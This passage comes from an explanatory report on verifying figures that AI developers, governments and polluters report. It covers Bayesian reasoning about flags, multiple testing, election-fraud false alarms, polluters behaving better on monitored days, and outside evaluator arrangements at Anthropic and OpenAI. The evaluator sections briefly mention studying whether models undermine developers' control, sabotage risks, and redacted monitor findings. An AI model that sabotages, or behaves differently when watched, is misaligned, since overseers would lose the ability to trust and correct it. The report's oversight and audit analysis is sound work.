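Only 40 of the 135 flagged figures, about 30 percent, are false, so a checker who accused every reporter with a flagged figure would be wrong more than two thirds of the time.

The same calculation is easier to extend when it uses odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection power / false positive rate)

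The odds before the test are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The ratio in brackets is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so a flag raises the odds to 8 to 19, which is again a probability of about 30 percent. A flag from a second, independent test with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 8 again. They become 64 to 19, a probability of about 77 percent.

The starting probability is usually a guess, but it strongly affects the result. One flag raises a starting probability of 1 percent to only 7 percent, but raises one of 20 percent to 67 percent. The checker can base the guess on how often earlier checks of similar figures found manipulation and on how much the reporter has to gain. It is best to write the guess down before running the test and to show the result for a range of starting probabilities.

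A test's error rates may also be unknown. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, found that digit tests did about as well as a coin toss at separating fraudulent elections from fair ones. A test that flags half of the fraudulent elections and half of the fair ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a flag doesn't change the odds of fraud. The political scientist Walter Mebane, who had developed a test based on second digits, replied in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* that the three had applied the test at the wrong level and relied on an unrealistic simulation, but he also said that the usefulness of such tests was an open question.

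### Two signals with the same source

The 77 percent figure assumes that honest figures that fail the first test are no more likely than other honest figures to fail the second. This is often untrue when both tests rely on the same data. For example, two newspapers may take their figures for a data center's power from the same press release, so it helped that some of Epoch AI's six estimates for the Abilene site came from its own models.

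Suppose the second test simply repeats the first result in some share of cases and is independent in the rest.

| Share of cases in which the second test repeats the first | Probability of manipulation after two flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 100% | 30% |

Even a small overlap between two tests makes an honest figure much more likely to fail both. The share of honest figures that fail both rises from 1 percent when the tests are independent to 1.9 percent when they overlap by 10 percent. A checker should therefore trace each signal back to whoever first collected the data.

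### Testing many figures at once

A test at the 5 percent level flags one honest figure in twenty. Suppose a checker re-runs 15 benchmark scores from each of 12 developers, and all 180 scores are honest. The test will flag about nine of them. Each developer has a 54 percent chance of having at least one flagged score, so about half of the developers will look suspicious.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. For 180 tests, the new level is 0.028 percent, and a gap has to exceed about 3.6 standard errors instead of 1.96. The chance of even one false positive in the whole survey is then at most 5 percent. But the correction makes real manipulation harder to detect. If a developer inflated a score by three standard errors, the chance of catching it would fall from 85 to 26 percent.

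*Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the US Environmental Protection Agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, used this correction for 1,032 tests. It compared satellite-based estimates of fine-particle pollution near each monitoring site on days when the site was on with estimates for days when it was off. The table shows how many sites had significantly dirtier air when they were off.

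| Type of site | Sites tested | Flagged at the 5% level | Flagged after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 609 | 71 | 22 |
| Intermittent | 423 | 230 | 151 |

At the 5 percent level, chance alone would flag about 15 daily and 11 intermittent sites in this direction. After the correction, 24 daily sites had significantly dirtier air when they were on, and 22 had significantly dirtier air when they were off. Among intermittent sites, 17 had significantly dirtier air when on and 151 when off. This suggests a real pattern at the intermittent sites, although the 151 results aren't all independent, because many sites follow the same calendar and the watchdog did not exclude wildfires, which can affect many sites at once.

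The correction for multiple tests works only if the checker counts every test, including those that found nothing. If a checker re-runs ten benchmarks and reports only the largest gap, the correction should still be for ten tests.

### The false alarm over the 2020 election

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 US presidential election, some of his supporters argued that Joe Biden's vote counts were fraudulent because their first digits did not follow Benford's law. Some used counts from precincts, the smallest voting districts, in cities such as Chicago. Physics World's *Benford's law and the 2020 US presidential election* gives Mebane's explanation of why genuine precinct counts fail this test. If each precinct in an area has about 1,000 votes, split fairly evenly between two candidates, most counts will begin with 4, 5 or 6. Mebane ran other tests on precinct counts from four of the places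 where people alleged fraud and found no sign of irregularity.

Some of the rebuttals also contained an error. Reuters and others said that numbers must span several orders of magnitude to follow Benford's law, but Hill (2020) proved in *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law* that a single tenfold range can be enough. The critics were still right to reject the test, because most of Biden's precinct counts in these cities had three digits, and numbers that all lie between 100 and 999 can't follow the law exactly.

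A better version of the argument used Pennsylvania's 67 counties, whose vote totals vary much more in size. Biden's totals had a chi-square of 16.69, above the critical value of 15.51, while Trump's had 5.68. *Benford's Law and County-Level Votes in US Presidential Elections*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, checked how unusual this was. It calculated the same statistic for both parties in every state with at least 40 counties, for the seven elections from 1996 to 2020. Of the 448 results, 64 were above the critical value, and 52 were higher than Biden's in Pennsylvania.

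If those elections were honest, the test's false positive rate was about 14 percent, not 5. Assuming the test detects 80 percent of fraud, a flag would then multiply the odds of fraud by 5.6 instead of 16. The true multiplier would be even lower, because a test on 67 numbers would miss most moderate distortions. Even a real anomaly in Biden's totals would not show who caused it.

One claim about the 2020 US election put the chance of Biden's victory at one in a quadrillion. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, found that the calculation only tested whether Biden had the same expected number of votes in particular states as Hillary Clinton in 2016. When they applied it to elections since 1960, it flagged 1,488 of 1,498 combinations of state and year. They recommend asking first whether an alleged anomaly is a fact, and then whether it is unusual. Likewise,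 before accusing an AI developer of reporting a false figure, a checker should run the same test on figures known to be accurate.

Recounts provide much more direct evidence than digits. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) collects audits from 856 local jurisdictions in 27 states, covering more than 6 percent of each candidate's votes. The audits changed the net presidential count by only about 0.007 percent.

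### How reporters adapt to a known test

A check can stop working once the people it covers know about it. *Juking the Stats?* (2014) tests growth figures from China's provinces against electricity data, which it describes as "relatively unnoticed" compared with GDP. But in June 2012 the Taipei Times (2012) reported that foreign investors, and even some Chinese officials, regarded electricity as the best measure of the economy. According to power industry executives, local and provincial officials were forcing plant managers to hide from Beijing how far electricity use had slowed. The slowdown still showed in record piles of unburned coal at the country's largest storage sites, which were harder to hide.

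Reporters can also adapt by behaving better only while someone is measuring. To save money, the EPA lets many air monitors run only every third or sixth day, and it used to publish the schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to study sites with monitors that ran every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, and the gap was over 7 percent where recent pollution had been close to the legal limit. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap, and at the other sites the gap disappeared when the monitor was retired.

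The monitors' readings could be accurate and still understate average pollution. Local governments may have openly helped reduce pollution on monitored days, since Zou found that cities were 10 percent more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on those days.

One remedy is to keep the monitoring calendar secret, and the EPA stopped posting it in December 2024. The agency also agreed to develop a screening tool for fine-particle data by January 2026. Random monitoring days would be even harder to predict, but technicians have to visit each site to collect the filters, which is cheaper on a fixed calendar. Daily monitoring removes the problem but costs about twice as much as monitoring every sixth day, according to the EPA estimates that Zou cites.

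Using several signals also makes it harder for cheaters to adapt, especially if some signals are difficult to fake. An official who wants to hide a slump has to alter the GDP figure, the electricity records and the coal piles so that they all agree. For elections, Mebane suggests giving every precinct some chance of a full audit and a much higher chance if it fails a routine test, so that a cheater who knows how to pass the test could still get caught.

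The penalty for getting caught also has to be severe enough to deter manipulation. Caixin Global's *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* (2017) reports that the harshest party penalty for manipulating data was losing Communist Party membership, and that local officials seemed to find the risk acceptable.

### Four degrees of conclusion

A checker should choose a conclusion no stronger than the evidence supports.

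| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Agreement with an independent signal that would probably have revealed a distortion large enough to matter | Chile's inflation figures, which closely matched online prices |
| Unexplained gap | A difference too large for measurement error, after matching definitions and allowing for the number of tests | Anthropic's GPQA Diamond score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 points above Epoch AI's |
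| Misleading presentation | Evidence that the figure describes something other than what readers would assume | Meta's LMArena rating for a special version of Llama 4 |
| Deliberate falsehood | Evidence that the figure is wrong and that the reporter knew it | Greece's reported deficit for 2009 |

Measurements alone can support the first two conclusions. To conclude that a presentation is misleading, the checker also needs to know what the reporter did, which may be in the fine print. Proving intent usually requires documents, witnesses or an admission, because a statistical test can't show what anyone knew.

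Some figures come close to proving intent without such evidence. Caixin Global reports that many Chinese companies kept reporting output after production had stopped. No reasonable choice of method could justify those figures, but a clerk might still have copied last month's number without knowing about the stoppage.

An accurate figure can still be meant to deceive, as Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results were. A checker should therefore decide separately whether a figure is wrong, whether it misleads and whether anyone meant it to.

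The EPA's watchdog reported an unexplained gap without accusing anyone. It wrote that its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site" but do show a risk of underreported pollution.

### Wrong accusations and the right to reply

A mistaken suspicion based on statistics can do serious harm. A Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison for murdering patients, in a case that began with statistics on incidents during her shifts. Another court declared her innocent in 2010. *Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) discusses her case and that of Ben Geen, a British nurse.

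A checker must establish that someone falsified a figure before looking for the person responsible. Investigators who suspect a health worker of killing patients are in a similar position. In most murder cases, investigators know there was a murder and need to find out who committed it. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a Royal Statistical Society report, points out that in health worker cases they must first establish whether there was a murder at all. The report notes that suspicion often begins with a surprising cluster of deaths. That cluster can't also serve as an independent test of the suspicion, so investigators need new evidence.

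Letting whoever reported a figure reply before publication is an easy way to catch mistakes. Grimmer's *In the voter fraud debate, be wary of junk science* criticizes researchers who used a change-of-address database to question people's ballots without letting those people correct the record. A checker should give an AI developer that chance by sending it the data, settings and calculations and allowing enough time to respond. The developer may be able to explain the gap immediately, for instance by showing that the checker tested a different version of the model.

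The checker also has to evaluate the reporter's reply. The EPA told its watchdog that the agency's own analyses did not support the watchdog's findings, but it didn't share those analyses. The watchdog made some technical corrections, kept its findings and published the EPA's response. A denial without data should change the odds that a figure is false very little, since honest and dishonest reporters can both issue one. Refusing to share data is also weak evidence of guilt when the data contain trade secrets.

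### Figures that nobody has tested

The opposite error is to treat a figure as confirmed because nobody has found a problem with it. If 5 percent of figures are false, an untested figure has a 5 percent chance of being false. Passing the test at the start of this section lowers the chance to about 1.2 percent (10 of the 865 figures that passed).

Passing a weak test hardly changes the probability that a figure is false. For example, if 5 percent of developers invented a quarter of their 40 benchmark scores, a developer that passed the last-digit test would still have a 4.6 percent chance of being one of them. A checker should therefore state how large a distortion the test could have detected before calling a figure "consistent".

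## Designing disclosures that outsiders can check

Many checks on AI developers fail because the developer didn't say exactly what it counted, didn't publish its settings, or holds the only records. A disclosure rule can remove these obstacles in advance. The European Union tried this with government budget figures.

### Europe's rules after the Greek crisis

When Greece misreported its deficit, Eurostat could question the figures but not audit the accounts behind them. Since July 2010, Council Regulation 679/2010 has allowed Eurostat to send inspectors to a country whose data look risky, and the government must show them the underlying accounts, including those of its regions and social security funds. A 2011 regulation introduced fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for euro countries that misreport their deficit or debt, on purpose or through serious negligence.

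In July 2015 Spain became the first country to be fined. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, fined it €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had left about €1.9 billion of health spending out of its accounts. The Council found that the region's audit office had been seriously negligent. Under the rules, fines start at 5 percent of the misreported amount, but Spain paid only about 1 percent, partly because a single regional body was at fault and Spain had cooperated. Spain challenged the fine in the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017. Austria received a similar fine in 2018 over debts in Salzburg.

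There is little evidence that these rules improved reporting. Eurostat began accepting Greece's figures without reservation in November 2010, but Greece had also made its statistical office independent that year, and its lenders were watching the budget closely. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

Other fields provide better evidence. The suspicious gap in American company profits vanished soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened accounting rules. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, tested audit rules directly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues left about half of 473 factories under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent a second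 team to repeat some of the measurements.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the particle limit, when the true share was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most.

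### What a checkable disclosure contains

An auditor needs a definite claim to test. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Compute, benchmark scores and incident counts are easier to standardize than risk as a whole. The table lists six requirements, each with a made-up example.

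| Requirement | What can happen without it | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definitions | A developer leaves later rounds of training out of the total | Training compute: 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, accurate to within 15%. Includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, excludes repeated calculations. Same definition as last year. |
| Model version and settings for every score | A special version gets the score, as with Llama 4 on LMArena | GPQA Diamond: 84.1%. Public version of November 3, temperature 1.0, no tools, average of 16 runs. Instructions and answers attached. |
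| Results promised before testing | A developer publishes the best five of 20 benchmarks, or sets a danger limit after seeing the score | Plan registered May 4: 20 benchmarks, danger limit of 40% on the virology test. All 20 results follow. |
| All attempts reported | The best of several runs looks like a typical one | SWE-bench Verified, five full runs: 70.1, 71.4, 69.2, 72.0 and 70.8%. Average 70.7%. No other runs. |
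| Number of transcripts searched | A developer that barely looks appears safest | July to September: 6 incidents in 12 million transcripts searched, out of 15 million. The search found 45 of 50 planted cases. |
| Preserved logs | Nobody can repeat the search or account for the chips | All job logs and transcripts kept until December 2031. An outside body holds a daily fingerprint of the files. |

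When a developer has good reason to change a definition, it should publish the figure under both the old and new definitions for at least one period, so that readers can see how much of the change in the figure came from the new definition.

The extra numbers in the incident entry let readers roughly estimate the total number of incidents, which they could not do from the count of 6 alone. The search found 90 percent of the planted cases, so the 6 incidents it found suggest that there were about 6.7 in the transcripts searched. If the other 3 million transcripts are similar, the total is about 8.

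A developer that doesn't want rivals to see its test plan in advance can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the plan produces a completely different hash. If the file also contains a long random number, nobody can discover the plan by trying likely versions. When the developer later publishes the file with the results, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the plan is the original.

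Registering a test plan leaves two loopholes. A developer could register several plans and reveal only the most flattering one, so each model should have a single registered plan. A developer could also run the tests privately before registering the plan, so it should register the plan before training ends.

The daily fingerprint in the last entry is also a hash. If the developer later deletes or edits a record, the files will no longer match the fingerprint the outside body holds. The checker still needs compute accounting to detect jobs the developer never logged, because the fingerprint can't reveal them.

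### Who could do the checking

No single group can see everything and also publish freely.

| Checker | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Needs no permission to test a released model | Cannot see internal records or unreleased models |
| Hired auditors | Can examine confidential records | The client usually chooses and pays them |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company and can follow unexpected leads | The company sets the terms and can end the arrangement |
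| Regulators | Can demand documents and impose fines | Often have fewer experts, and may have to keep findings secret |
| Whistleblowers | May know what the company left out | Nobody can count on one coming forward |

Testing released models misses much of what happens earlier in development. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work itself, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

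People who correct their own institution's figures need legal protection. Georgiou, whose study of manipulated statistics is the source of several cases above, ran Greece's statistical office when it corrected the 2009 deficit. In 2017 a Greek court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without a vote by the office's board.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

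In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to its internal tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the material would help attackers and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. METR sees much of this material and publishes its own conclusions, with reasons and evidence.

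Anthropic gives six people at the third-party evaluator METR access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic excludes architecture because METR also works with other companies and could leak it by accident, but it can make an exception when the architecture matters to a risk. The six work under an enforceable contract, and other METR staff can't see their work.

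METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risk level and incidents, and of how well Anthropic's safeguards work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require redactions in categories set in advance, and that Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. METR may also tell readers what access it had.

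Other evaluators get less. Anthropic divides them into three levels, and METR is the only one at the top.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrow study needs, as chosen by Anthropic | With Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader | Without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluator can say whether they were justified |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | As for level 2 |

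An earlier review shows how much redactions can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but it had already removed material from the public version of its own report, including examples of worrying behavior and how its monitors responded. According to 春夏冬, after the three reviewers saw this material, they thought two risks of sabotage were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version implied. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

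The right to disclose redactions is therefore valuable in itself. In its November review of Anthropic's report, METR could say whether the company had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

A year earlier, OpenAI had kept much tighter control. The contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing and classified the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

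On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Two of them published their own accounts of the terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects statements from all sides.

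| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with no payment |
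| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo Research's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

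Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended on unreleased models. The full version of its report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and say which ones OpenAI declined.

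In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that the assessors have narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

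The complaint about Slack matters for incident counts because an assessor who can read only the records OpenAI selects may never learn of an incident that staff discussed but didn't log. The four assessments also concentrate on alignment and safeguards. None covers total training compute or ordinary benchmark scores, so checking those still depends on regulators and on outsiders who re-run the tests.

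An assessment can also cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of waiting for releases, so a company can't avoid scrutiny of a model by keeping it internal. But the companies still had to approve any non-public information that METR used in the public report.

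### Proposals and laws for audits

All these agreements are voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, would turn such access into a regular audit of the whole company, covering its models, computing hardware and safety decisions. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as the minimum for all frontier developers.
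- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 requires auditors to take still less for granted. It isn't yet feasible, either technically or organizationally.
- At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. This isn't feasible yet either.

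An "audited" figure may still be false. A checker reading a clean report at AAL-1 or AAL-2 should ask which records the auditors examined themselves and which they accepted on the company's word. The proposal would also attach conditions to each finding, so that it expires if, for example, the developer changes the model.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. These suit things that change slowly, such as how a company stores its logs or who can stop a release. They work less well for benchmark scores, because developers can change a model within days. The proposal would combine periodic audits with reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and with automatic monitoring in between.

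Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. King, who supports the bill and works at the Foundation for American Innovation, says it would license independent verification organizations. They would assess whether each very large developer has a safety framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. Because they would be assessing the framework, an approved developer could still publish a misleading score.

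A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes a bill that would create an emergency power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and willful violations would be crimes. The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, so other states probably couldn't copy Illinois's audits.

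The bill went to House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Secrecy, cost and dependent auditors

A rival could learn from a developer's exact compute figure or a description of how it trained a model. But most entries in the table of requirements, such as how many times a developer ran a benchmark or how many transcripts it searched, reveal little of commercial value. For compute, a developer could publish a range and show the exact figure to a regulator.

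Security is a stronger objection. A list of the incidents that monitors missed could help attackers, and each outsider with access to a model adds an account that they could steal. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. This protects the material but leaves the public relying on fewer people's judgment.

Publishing settings takes little work because the developer already has them, but a thorough review takes far more. When the biosecurity organization SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of one Anthropic risk report, it received 110 extra pages and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. A small company could struggle to support such reviews. For that reason, the FRONTIER Act would cover only the few developers that spend the most on AI research,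 one of its sponsors argues in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors' dependence on their clients is a serious problem. Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or the government should eventually pay evaluators, but neither exists yet as a source of funding, so it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. With that much at stake, Accenture has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

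An evaluator that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because the company controls the evaluator's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also proposes an official body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created for auditors of listed companies. In Gujarat, a second team provided a similar check on auditors by repeating their measurements.

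### Safe harbors and fines

Heavy penalties can make reporting worse. A developer that finds an incident nobody else knows about saves money by hiding it if

cost of reporting > chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in delays and lost sales, and outsiders have a 5 percent chance of discovering it if the developer hides it. The penalty for hiding it must exceed $400 million for reporting to be cheaper. A $10 million fine would add only $0.5 million to the expected cost of hiding it. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide revenue could reach $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but regulators rarely impose the maximum.

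If the chance of discovery rose to 50 percent, for instance through preserved logs and embedded evaluators, the necessary penalty would fall to $40 million. It would also fall to $40 million if the cost of reporting dropped from $20 million to $2 million, even if the chance of discovery stayed at 5 percent.

Safe harbors, rules that protect people from punishment if they meet certain conditions, are one way to reduce the risk of disclosing problems. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA program within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The program receives many reports of near misses that regulators would otherwise be unlikely to hear about, though nobody knows how many pilots stay silent.

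A safe harbor could let a reckless developer escape punishment by reporting everything promptly. To prevent this, a safe harbor for AI developers could exclude repeated or deliberate violations and leave victims free to sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a different kind, for outside researchers and auditors who test models in good faith and follow established practices. It also warns against leaving a gap in liability.

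Fines work better when they punish false or incomplete reports than when they punish the incident itself, because a fine for the incident discourages reporting it. Cruise, for example, was penalized for its incomplete report of a crash, not for the crash. Spain told Eurostat in May 2012 that its deficit figures needed correcting. Its cooperation reduced the fine, but it still had to pay, which may discourage others from reporting their own errors.

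Neither a safe harbor for reporting incidents nor a fine for hiding them affects a developer that never looks for them. A law would also have to require developers to run a search of a stated size, with planted cases to test whether the search finds them, and penalize developers that don't run it.
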